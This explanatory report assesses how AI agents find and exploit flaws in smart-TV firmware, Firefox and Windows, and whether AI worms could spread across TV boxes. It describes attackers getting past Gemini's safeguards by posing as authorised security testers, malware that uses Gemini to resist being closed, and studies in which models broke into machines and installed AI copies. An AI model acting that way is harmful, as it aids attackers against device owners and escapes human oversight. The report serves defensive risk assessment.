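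AI companies can't easily tell these uses apart, because an owner looking for tracking and an attacker looking for a flaw may ask an agent to read the same code. According to VPNLab, some researchers who study their own devices are moving to open-weight models that run on their own computers. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, also sees such models as the future of this work. They would spare owners from mistaken bans but also let attackers work without an AI company watching.

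## How well AI agents find and exploit device flaws

Calif's test on a Samsung television produced neither a success rate nor a cost figure. Larger studies give such figures for other targets, mainly routers and similar devices, the Firefox browser and Windows. Their results apply to televisions only to the extent that televisions have similar software and present similar obstacles.

### Firmware from routers and similar devices

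Firmware is hard for an AI model to analyze because the software for one device can consist of thousands of files, many in machine code, and a single flaw may involve several of them. A model working alone tends to lose information from earlier files as it goes. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness called FirmHive that lets an agent delegate parts of the job to other agents, which can delegate further.

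The researchers tested FirmHive on real firmware from a public collection, about 49 packages judging by the averages they report. They gave it the firmware without source code and a short instruction to find complete paths from outside input to a dangerous operation. Using the DeepSeek-V3.1 model, FirmHive took an average of 2.3 hours and 17.4 million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies measure and bill usage) per package. It reported 1,802 flaws, while two leading tools that don't use language models reported 1,109 and 644.

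The paper's summary describes all 1,802 alerts as vulnerabilities, but the researchers checked only a sample by hand. They confirmed 142 of 200 alerts that FirmHive had classed as real and rejected 42. The paper does not explain the other 16. They also checked 100 alerts that FirmHive had dismissed and found that 26 were real flaws. If the first sample is typical, about 1,280 of the 1,802 are real.

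Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as real if an attacker with a valid login and a connection to the device could exploit it. A stranger on the internet has neither, so many of these flaws would be useless for a mass attack. The researchers judged whether each flaw was exploitable, which is easier than building a working exploit.

The harness affected the results more than the choice of model did. FirmHive averaged 36.8 alerts per package, while a general coding agent with the same model and tools averaged 1.1. The share of FirmHive's alerts that were correct stayed between 68.5% and 73% across four models from different companies. Those models are now old, so today's might do better.

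False alarms are a common complaint in this field. *FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a weakness of language models that only read firmware, and combines the models with fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. *PANGOLIN* also uses models to guide fuzzing, by working out which hidden web functions a device has and what input they expect.

AI systems also look for a limited range of flaws. According to *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of the firmware that a chip's security depends on, existing AI systems for home devices look for mistakes in handling input. Most of FirmHive's alerts were of this kind, but 404 concerned scripts and web pages, including ways to bypass a login. Both kinds matter for televisions, since the LG flaws Bitdefender found in 2023 included unchecked input and a faulty pairing check.

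Newer models still needed help with firmware in an Arizona State University study, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 small packages of real firmware, along with tools that turn machine code into something readable. The agents identified open-source programs inside the firmware and checked whether publicly known flaws were still present. The researchers found vulnerabilities but are withholding the product names and details until the makers have fixed them. The paper doesn't report the number of confirmed flaws, the number of false alarms or the cost, so it is better evidence of how agents behave than of how often they succeed.

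One agent reported that a device used blank encryption keys for Bluetooth. It withdrew the finding after a researcher made it test the claim and the device's traffic showed that the suspect code was not in use. The agent mostly guessed when the researchers asked for vulnerabilities without pointing it to the open-source parts or requiring tests.

The same team also looked for flaws in the Linux kernel, which smart TVs use. With AI help, they found around 200 different crashes in the current kernel, and more than 20 of the flaws behind them already have catalogue numbers. They then built an exploit for one flaw. The agent failed for two days to get past one of the kernel's protections, until a human expert found a way around it. The agent then finished most of the remaining work, with some further guidance. An old television kernel probably has fewer such protections, so an attacker may need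 less help there.

### Turning patches into exploits

Finding a new flaw means searching a whole program for a mistake that may not be there. A patch narrows the search to the few places where the old and new versions differ, at least one of which contained the mistake. Developing an exploit from those differences used to take specialists weeks, which gave people time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

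Their team at Anthropic measured how much AI shortens this delay. In one test, six of its models tried to exploit flaws that 18 patches had fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. The models had no internet access, but they received each code change, its severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. A second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret. In that test, the models received the old and new programs, a readable reconstruction of the code, public lists of function names, and Microsoft's short notice about each flaw.

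A crash counted as a success only if the model had triggered the intended flaw. A Firefox exploit had to read a secret file that was supposed to be out of reach, and a Windows exploit had to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Each model had three attempts per flaw. The results for Anthropic's two strongest models were:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
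| Crash Firefox's engine (18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Exploit Firefox's engine (18 flaws) | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows (21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows (21 flaws) | 0 | 8 |

Many models could trigger a flaw, but only Mythos Preview regularly turned one into an exploit. It produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each.

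The checks were strict. For Windows, a grader rebuilt each exploit, ran it on a fresh machine and looked for cheating. But Anthropic was testing its own products with their safeguards switched off, and the published times are the best of three attempts. The Firefox test also used the engine by itself, so an attacker would still need to escape the browser's sandbox. Xiao and colleagues write that one person with no special expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, but their Firefox run took longer than that and depended on a harness that experts had built.

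In a separate run of 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview triggered seven flaws on all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

Another benchmark, created by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, is more relevant to televisions. It tests whether models can write complete exploits for flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium. LG and Samsung build their TV browsers on Chromium. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview beat every other model evaluated on this benchmark and two others. These results make old TV browsers a plausible target, though an exploit for a desktop computer might not work with a television's chip and older version of V8.

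Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5, which Bajaj and colleagues class, like Mythos, as specialised for security. The best models can therefore probably do more now than the June figures show.

The danger to a product depends on how long it goes without the patch. A Windows exploit starts to become less useful within days, as computers install the update. On a television past its support period, the same kind of exploit keeps working until the owner throws the set away. A fix to Chromium or Linux for laptops can also reveal the same flaw in televisions. Xiao and colleagues expect devices whose firmware only the vendor can change to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

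On unsupported TVs, AI agents help attackers more by reducing the money and skill needed than by saving time. An attacker who needed two months to exploit a flaw in 2020 could still have used the exploit on one for years, but may not have had a good enough reason to spend two months of an expert's time attacking a TV.

### Obstacles particular to televisions

Closed firmware is less of an obstacle than it was. The Windows results show that a strong model can work without source code, and FirmHive did so with a weaker model, though both had helpful tools. Bajaj and colleagues found that models were poor at finding flaws in raw machine code but did better once a decompiler, a program that reconstructs readable code, had processed it. In one experiment, the decompiler was accidentally not running, but the agent still found problems using a simpler tool. Television makers are unlikely to publish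 function names as Microsoft does, so the work would be slower on their firmware.

None of these studies shows AI overcoming firmware encryption. They used firmware that researchers had already unpacked, so the results don't cover packages that nobody could open. An attacker facing an encrypted update would first need another way to get at the software inside.

The number of hardware versions matters less for finding flaws, because an agent can repeat the same analysis with little effort. At FirmHive's average speed, analyzing 100 firmware packages would take 230 hours one after another, or about 2.3 hours on 100 computers. It is less clear that AI makes it easy to adapt an exploit to each version. Anthropic's test required one working exploit per flaw on one version of the software, and Calif used a single television. Manufacturers reduce this obstacle when they put the same software on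 many models.

AI has made some progress on the shortage of test devices. Researchers can sometimes run firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device, but the firmware often fails to start because it expects particular hardware and settings. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used a group of AI agents to supply what the firmware expects. The study tested 10,033 firmware packages from a public collection and counted a success when the device's web service responded. FirmPilot succeeded with 52.39% of the packages, compared with 25.49% for an established automatic tool and 5.43% for Claude Code, used as a general coding agent without FirmPilot's harness.

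FirmPilot still failed on nearly half the packages, and Shen and colleagues don't mention testing any televisions. A television would probably be harder to imitate than a router because more of its software depends on special video and graphics chips. Even if an imitated device's web page responds, the rest of the device may not behave normally. Bajaj and colleagues' agent needed a person to handle equipment, and it asked the researchers to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic, recommending brands and models. The need for physical equipment is a nuisance rather than a serious barrier to attacking televisions, since an attacker can buy a used set.

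The models in the Windows test worked on a copy running on a computer, so they could crash it repeatedly and learn from each failure. Calif's agent could do much the same because researchers restarted the television for it. But nobody has measured how often an AI-written exploit would work the first time on a stranger's TV. The eight Windows exploits did work on fresh machines, but those machines were identical to the ones used for practice.

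None of the tests had to get past a home router. AI does not change which connections a router blocks, and an attacker who cannot deliver an exploit to a television gains nothing from a better one. However, routers also run firmware, and attackers have already asked AI to help find flaws in it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group that posed as security experts to get Google's Gemini model to look for flaws in TP-Link router firmware. The report mentions no working exploit from that effort, so it is evidence of interest more than of success.

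### AI in real attacks

The same report described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step in a web-based tool for managing computers, but only for someone who already had a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw.

In September, Google had still seen no fully autonomous attack on real targets, but on 16 November 2026 it reported one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack in detail. Google's researchers found a server running a system they named exploit_agent, which combined several AI models. The system monitored security updates to widely used software, identified what each had fixed, wrote exploits and used them without a person directing the steps.

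The system studied popular web applications rather than televisions, and data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The server held data stolen from victims, so some attacks had succeeded, but Google did not disclose how many (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

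This is the best evidence that criminals already do what Anthropic measured in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about televisions because a television behind a router, unlike a website, doesn't have to accept connections from strangers. Web applications are also easy to copy and test. Google's analysts think attackers may get more from known flaws than from hunting for zero-days, since a patch narrows the code the AI has to study.

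Two other episodes in the report show uneven results. After a disclosure about print-management software in late August, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, attackers who had probably also used AI hit hundreds of organisations. But when developers patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Automated attacks also leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect, although a household is unlikely to look for them on its television.

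Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published on 25 August 2026, describes a botnet whose malware runs on Linux devices with 64-bit ARM processors, which are common in phones, televisions and many other products. Joe Security does not list televisions among the targets or say how many devices were infected.

The AI in this botnet helps the operator manage hijacked devices but does not break into any itself. It runs only for the controller, the operator's management computer, which uses the GLM-5.2 model through an online service. The controller sends the model information about the botnet and the controller's own state, and the model proposes actions. Some minor actions, such as record-keeping, can happen automatically, but the operator has to approve those with greater effects, such as running commands or changing files. The hijacked devices contain no model and use ordinary code to scan for new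 victims and spread the malware. Joe Security concludes that the system is not fully autonomous.

A Russian hacker used an agent more directly. He told Google's coding tool that he was an authorised security tester, and it helped him create a botnet (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*). The case shows that an attacker may need to say very little to get past a model's safeguards, but the botnet was small.

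AI has also helped malware keep control of a device. Google's May report describes PromptSpy, a malicious Android app that sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini suggests. It does this partly to keep itself from being closed. PromptSpy seems designed for phones, since it can record and replay an owner's lock pattern. Televisions and boxes that run Android share much of their software with phones, but there is no report of PromptSpy on one.

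### Whether neglected devices become worth attacking

The main reason to worry about televisions is economic. Few people studied them, compared with phones or Windows, because an exploit took a lot of expert time and the reward was modest. If AI lowers the cost to the $2,000 that Anthropic measured for Windows, an attacker who could reach 100,000 sets with the same flaw would spend two cents per set. A television exploit might cost ten times as much, because function names are missing and the work requires a real device, but that would be 20 cents per set. An AI agent would also have years of unpatched flaws in shared software to work with.

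This calculation leaves out the cost of reaching the 100,000 sets. It also compares AI with human experts, whereas a criminal would compare it with the cheapest method. For TV boxes, that method often involves no exploit. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that Google acted in November against a botnet that relied on a backdoor in the devices' firmware. Google linked the backdoor to Videostrong, a TV box manufacturer, and said the company had sold access to criminals. Older methods also remain in use elsewhere. Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (August 2026) describes a new botnet built on Mirai's ten-year-old design.

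John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Televisions have many such issues, but so do web servers, which are easier to reach and usually hold more valuable data.

The evidence so far supports the view that criminals have cheaper options. No television is named as a target in these accounts of AI in real attacks, and the largest botnets of TV devices grew without AI-written exploits. This may not change soon for uncertified boxes, because criminals who can buy access from the manufacturer would gain little from even a free exploit.

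Police and technology companies are making the trade in infected boxes riskier. If the boxes become harder to use, attackers may find branded televisions more attractive. This is a forecast, as is Anthropic's warning, reported in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026), that small AI models may soon copy themselves between cheap devices. Makers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before attackers do, but this won't protect an unsupported television if the maker doesn't fix the flaws it finds.

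## Whether AI could spread itself across TV devices

A worm is a program that copies itself from one device to another without human action. Worms existed long before today's AI models. The term "AI worm" can mean two things.

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of passwords or exploits that its author chose. It tries them on every device it can contact, and fails wherever none of them work. Mirai spread this way, and so does ToxNetV2, even though its controller uses an AI model.

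A remotely directed worm gets its instructions from an AI model running elsewhere, perhaps on the attacker's server or a hijacked computer. The infected device sends information to the model and carries out the instructions it gets back, which even a cheap TV box can do. Such a worm can adapt to unfamiliar devices, but if the authorities shut down the machines that run the model, the copies stop receiving instructions.

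A self-contained AI worm carries its own model and runs it on the devices it infects, so police have no central server to seize and no AI company can cut off its access. Anthropic's October 2026 warning was about this kind of worm. Televisions and TV boxes are poor hosts because they have much less memory and processing power than AI models normally need.

### Early tests of self-copying

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on tasks that a model would have to complete to copy itself. The models were good at using services that rent out computing power. They struggled to set up copies on other machines and to keep access to those machines, and none could do every part of the process.

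By May 2026, Palisade Research, an American organisation, had told newer GPT, Claude and Qwen models to break into computers in which the researchers had planted security flaws, and to install copies of themselves there. Some succeeded. Euronews (2026) reported that this was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication.

Only Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their models' files, so the researchers asked GPT and Claude to install Qwen instead, according to theslop-news.pages.dev's *ai can hack computers and clone itself researchers watched*. The article gives success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.4 and 33% for one version of Qwen. The outlet is obscure, so these figures are provisional.

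Some security experts thought the test was too easy. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly compares test environments like this one to "soft jelly" and says the results might look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports another objection, that moving a large model means transferring hundreds of gigabytes, which would look suspicious on a monitored network.

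Both objections apply well to large models on company networks, but less well to small models in homes. A model with 26 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes up about 13 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte. A household that streams films every evening would probably not notice that much traffic, and few households monitor their networks.

### A worm on a simulated company network

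*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of an AI-driven worm. Researchers mainly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute built a prototype and released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help. The researchers withheld much of the design to avoid helping criminals.

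The averages for the 15 runs were:

| Stage | Average number | Share of all 33 machines | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities identified | 31.3 | 94.8% | – |
| Machines exploited | 23.1 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Machines running a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88.3% |

The worm exploited 70% of the network's 33 machines. The paper reports 73.8% because it divides by the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities. Its other headline figure, the 61.8% of machines that copies of the worm reached, is a share of all 33.

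The worm identified the right vulnerability in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. In most failures, it picked a suitable approach but made mistakes in the attack code. It compensated by retrying, often from a different infected machine. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts per machine would have succeeded on about 82% of machines. The worm reached only 70% in a week, so some machines must have been much harder to attack than others. It had particular trouble with web applications and Windows.

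Guan and colleagues also tested three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. The worm gained root access in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three vulnerabilities, it had a document containing public instructions for the exploit, so the result is better evidence that it could follow new instructions than that it could work out an exploit alone. This still matters for televisions, which can remain vulnerable to published flaws for years.

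David Lie, who gave the researchers feedback on their paper, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while this one "can learn". The worm gathered information as it spread, such as passwords from one machine that worked on another, but its model did not change during the runs.

### Why the worm needed powerful processors

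The prototype's model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, a type found in data centres, research groups and some companies. A TV box with 4 GB has a twentieth of that memory. The worm could infect weaker devices, but the copies on them had to send their questions to a machine with a suitable processor, so a copy on a television would be directed remotely.

Five of the 33 machines represented computers with such processors, but in the main runs the model ran on a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a hijacked machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI-driven threats are "no longer theoretical". Their tests support this for the separate parts, but the main runs did not show a worm running entirely on processors it had captured.

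The network was also easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and could contact every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers acknowledge this. They left out the problems of finding rare targets and avoiding detection because they wanted to measure how well the worm could reason about and exploit realistic flaws.

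A home network differs from this one in that it may have only one or two TV devices and no data-centre processor. A worm that runs out of targets in one home has to get through another home's router to keep spreading, and the experiment did not test this.

### Anthropic's tests with small models

Anthropic studied whether a worm could work without powerful processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published on 12 October, reported several separate tests. Some press accounts merged them into a single story about an AI spreading through TV boxes, which did not happen.

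In one test, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 model across 15 real Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each. The model was too large for any single box. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 for all 15, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, would take about 43 minutes. The test shows that cheap TV hardware can run a moderately capable model, though very slowly. The researchers installed the model on the boxes by hand, so the test doesn't show that a model could get onto them by itself.

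In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters installed and ran an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. This is hard for ordinary malware because each type needs different software and produces different errors. 华尔街见闻 reports that a Qwen model installed Meta's Llama 3.1, so again the AI was not strictly copying itself. The hardware included a Mac and a high-end graphics card, both much more powerful than a TV box.

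The researchers tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. They placed the worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. If those counts include the starting machine, as Nolan's account implies, it made 34 of 35 possible jumps.

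Smaller open-weight models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, and none completed the chain. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm that improved this way would become more reliable on hardware that earlier copies had encountered, without anyone retraining the model.

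None of the experiments combined all the parts of a self-contained AI worm on TV devices:

| Test | What directed the work | What it installed | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | GPT, Claude or Qwen | Qwen | Computers with planted flaws |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model on data-centre processors | The worm; its model only in separate tests | 33 virtual machines with planted flaws |
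| Zhou and Freeman, TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, in pieces | 15 real TV boxes |
| Zhou and Freeman, spreading | GLM-5.2 | A model with 8 billion parameters | Eight imitation Android devices with open access |

### Whether the test was built to succeed

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, was the study's most direct critic. He pointed out that the researchers' own testing software started the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password or login. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the researchers had "engineered" the test to succeed and still had not shown what their headline claimed.

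The second part of that criticism is largely right. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on the devices it was spreading to, so it installed a much smaller model on them. In this test, GLM-5.2 acted like the controller of a remotely directed worm, and the small model that could run on cheap devices was the payload. Small models failed when they had to do the whole job.

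A weaker objection is that the researchers told the programs to spread. This would count heavily against a claim that AI models want to escape, but a criminal releasing a worm would also have to start the first copy and would tell it to spread.

The test's most important simplification was open access to the devices. This removes most of the difficulty of attacking a branded television, where an attacker would otherwise have to get past the pairing check or exploit some other flaw. Many cheap TV boxes are almost this open in practice, as Kimwolf showed. But the test left out getting into separate home networks, the step that made Kimwolf unusual.

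Zhou and Freeman acknowledge these limits, calling their evaluations "simplified" and saying that a worm of this kind may be slow. In their title, they claim only that models "may be capable" of replication, which is more cautious than some of the headlines that followed. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), also noted that the tests removed some security steps. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in a warning about open-weight ones. That is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the tests, especially on real devices with their normal protections.

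### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models (30 billion parameters or fewer) will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say small self-contained worms may be possible soon after.

AI models could plausibly seem to gain the ability to copy themselves suddenly, because copying takes several steps that must all succeed, and a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Suppose a model has to find a target, get permission to run programs on it, set up the AI model and start the next copy. If it has an 80% chance of success at each of these four steps, it completes all of them 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so about 81% of the time.

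A worm can spread without being very reliable. It grows if each copy produces more than one new copy on average before someone removes it. A copy that succeeds with one target in ten, but has time to try 20, produces two new copies on average. Guan and colleagues' prototype spread widely even though more than half of its attempts to take over a machine failed.

The forecast is less convincing as a prediction about televisions. It involves matching GLM-5.2 in a test with open access, where eight machines shared a network and had enough power to run the software. A small model on real TV boxes would have to do the same work at a fraction of a token per second, on devices that people switch off, and find a way into each new home. The forecast could come true in December even if nobody has solved these problems.

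Past improvement also doesn't reliably predict future improvement. Developers of small models have concentrated on skills such as writing code, which also helped with replication. That may continue, but the next model of a given size may not improve at the same rate on long tasks, where small models are weakest. The clearest confirmation would be a model small enough to run on the target devices completing the whole chain on them without a larger model directing it.

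### How fast it could grow

Zhou and Freeman expect a small-model worm to double its number of devices every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to about 1.05 million (2²⁰) after 20 doublings, or 60 days.

Mirai spread far faster. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructed its growth and found an initial doubling time of 75 minutes. At that rate, 20 doublings take 25 hours. Mirai's growth slowed as it ran short of targets, but the comparison shows how much reasoning slows an AI worm, which has to read, plan and write at each new device instead of just trying a password and moving on.

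Guan and colleagues' prototype took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Starting from one machine, that is about four doublings, or one roughly every 30 hours on average. It would be wrong to extend that average to a million devices, because the growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, and because the test had fast processors.

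A three-day doubling time looks optimistic at the speed measured in the TV-box test if the model has to run for every takeover. In three days, 15 boxes with a combined speed of 0.39 tokens a second produce about 101,000 tokens. To double, the group has to take over another 15 boxes, which leaves roughly 6,700 tokens for each, very little for a task that may need hundreds of requests. If each new box took 200 requests with 500-token replies, the group would need about three days per box, and the number of boxes would take about a month to double.

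A worm could spread faster by reusing attacks that had worked on identical boxes. It would then need the AI model only for unfamiliar devices and would otherwise spread much like an ordinary worm. This is plausible for cheap TV boxes because many run similar software. AI would therefore help a worm least on these boxes, which are the largest known group of easy targets.

The 60-day figure also assumes that nobody removes the worm. If owners, internet providers or rival criminals cleaned 10% of the infected devices each day, the doubling time would rise from three days to about 5.3, and the worm would take about 106 days to reach a million devices. If they cleaned around 23% a day, it would stop growing. The calculation assumes unlimited targets as well, but estimates for Kimwolf suggest that its method gave it between one and two million devices. A worm using the same weakness would slow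 down before reaching that number.

Splitting a model across boxes also makes the worm fragile. The 15 boxes in Anthropic's test were on one local network. Few homes have 15, so a real group would have to connect boxes in different households over the internet. If each box were available 95% of the time, all 15 would be available together only about 46% of the time. Spare copies of each piece would help, but would require more boxes.

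华尔街见闻 describes a botnet of two million boxes in which every 15 run one copy of a model. The roughly 133,000 copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, equal to the output of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, though, the total would be about 52,000, or 26 processors by the same comparison. That is a modest amount of computing power for two million hijacked devices, and each copy would be too slow for most uses. Criminals who controlled that many boxes would probably earn more by selling the internet connections.

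Slow growth gives defenders time, as Guan and colleagues note about their own worm. That time helps more on a company network, where someone can install patches or disconnect machines, than among uncertified TV boxes whose makers may never issue an update. A self-contained worm could therefore spread slowly and still be hard to remove.

### Why exploits may matter more

Tests of what AI models can do don't measure how much harm attackers would cause with them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models this harm for attackers who use AI to develop worms that damage data, similar to WannaCry and NotPetya.

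The WannaCry and NotPetya worms struck in 2017 and needed no AI. Guan and colleagues write that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, while NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a Windows vulnerability for which a patch had been available for months. Their great advantage was an exploit that worked over a network, required no action from the victim and succeeded on a huge number of similar computers.

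Such an exploit is hard to obtain, and without one a worm cannot spread between real devices, however well an AI model directs it. The laboratory tests avoided this problem by planting flaws or leaving access open.

Among publicly documented attacks on branded televisions, the closest to a self-spreading one is the series that gave attackers root access to LG sets from the same network. A worm could use such an exploit to move between LG televisions in a hotel. In an ordinary home, it would run out of LG sets almost immediately, and it would have to get past the router to reach the next home. An exploit that also got past routers would be much more valuable, but no documented attack on a branded set has included one.

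NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is a poor guide to what a television worm would cost, because NotPetya destroyed data that companies needed to operate, while a television holds little that its owner could not replace. Most of the harm from a television worm would fall on other people, through floods of traffic, fraud and attacks on computers in the same homes. That harm could range from trivial to very large depending on what the worm's operators did with the devices, and there are too few comparable cases to estimate it precisely.

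AI may well make powerful exploits easier to get, as Anthropic's Windows tests suggest, but the models that write them best are far too large to run on a TV box. A person using a large model to prepare an ordinary worm is therefore a more immediate danger than a small model running on televisions. Such a worm could spread in hours without any AI on the devices it infected.

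## Technical ways to reduce the risk

An attacker who wants to use flaws to hijack many televisions must complete five steps: find a flaw, turn it into an exploit, reach the device, repeat this across many models and keep control. Blocking any one step stops the attack. But many defences arrive as updates, and a set past its support period no longer gets them. It can rely only on protections that the maker built in before the sale or on ones outside the television.

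### Makers

Automatic updates reduce the risk most while the manufacturer still provides them. A patch removes the flaw, so exploits for it stop working. Each update is also signed, and the TV checks the signature, which makes it harder for an intruder to install altered firmware and keep control after a restart. The TV keeps checking signatures after the last update, but flaws found later are not patched.

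Makers can also leave fewer services open to the network. Bitdefender's attack on LG sets used a service that lets a phone control the television, and over 91,000 devices exposed that service to the internet. Most attackers could not reach such a service if it stayed off until the owner turned it on, and then accepted connections only from devices in the home. This adds a step to set-up, but the protection lasts as long as the set. A maker could also use a set's final update to switch off its old browser, though owners would reasonably object to losing something they had paid for.

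Stronger isolation makes exploits harder to build. In Calif's test, a stricter sandbox could have blocked Codex's route to root even before anyone knew about the flaw. This protection keeps working after the support period ends, but it takes engineering time and can break apps that rely on the looser rules.

Another option is to write software in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Many flaws come from programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for them, and these languages prevent most such mistakes. They would not have prevented the four flaws Bitdefender found in LG TVs or the design error that Codex found, because none of these was a memory mistake. Rewriting old code is also expensive, and a TV maker often cannot rewrite its chip supplier's drivers. A sensible place to start is new code that handles files and traffic from untrusted sources.

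A programme for reporting flaws costs relatively little and can give the maker a chance to fix a flaw before criminals find it. If the maker no longer supports the TV, though, a report may lead only to a warning.

### AI-assisted bug-finding and repair

TV makers can use AI to search their own software for flaws before attackers do. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. A TV maker could run the same kind of search with better access than most attackers have, since it has its own source code and plenty of TVs to test on.

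Fixing the flaws takes longer. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures in May as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. By November, the share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to nearly 4,500.

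Some of that backlog is recent, and 3,225 of the reports went to the projects without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. Anthropic blames the backlog on the limited number of people available to assess flaws and to design and deploy patches. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, but the fix still has a long route to a television, through the chip supplier and then the TV maker.

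AI can write patches as well as find flaws, which should speed up part of the process of getting fixes to TVs. Staff at the manufacturer still have to test each patch on each TV model and decide whether to release it.

### Proving that software is safe

Testing can reveal flaws in a program, but it cannot try every possible input. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program behaves as specified for all permitted inputs, and a separate program checks the proof. Formal verification used to take years of expert work, so few companies attempted it.

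Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that each test part of a library. For each one, Claude had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded for 239 of these tests and that the work took a few weeks.

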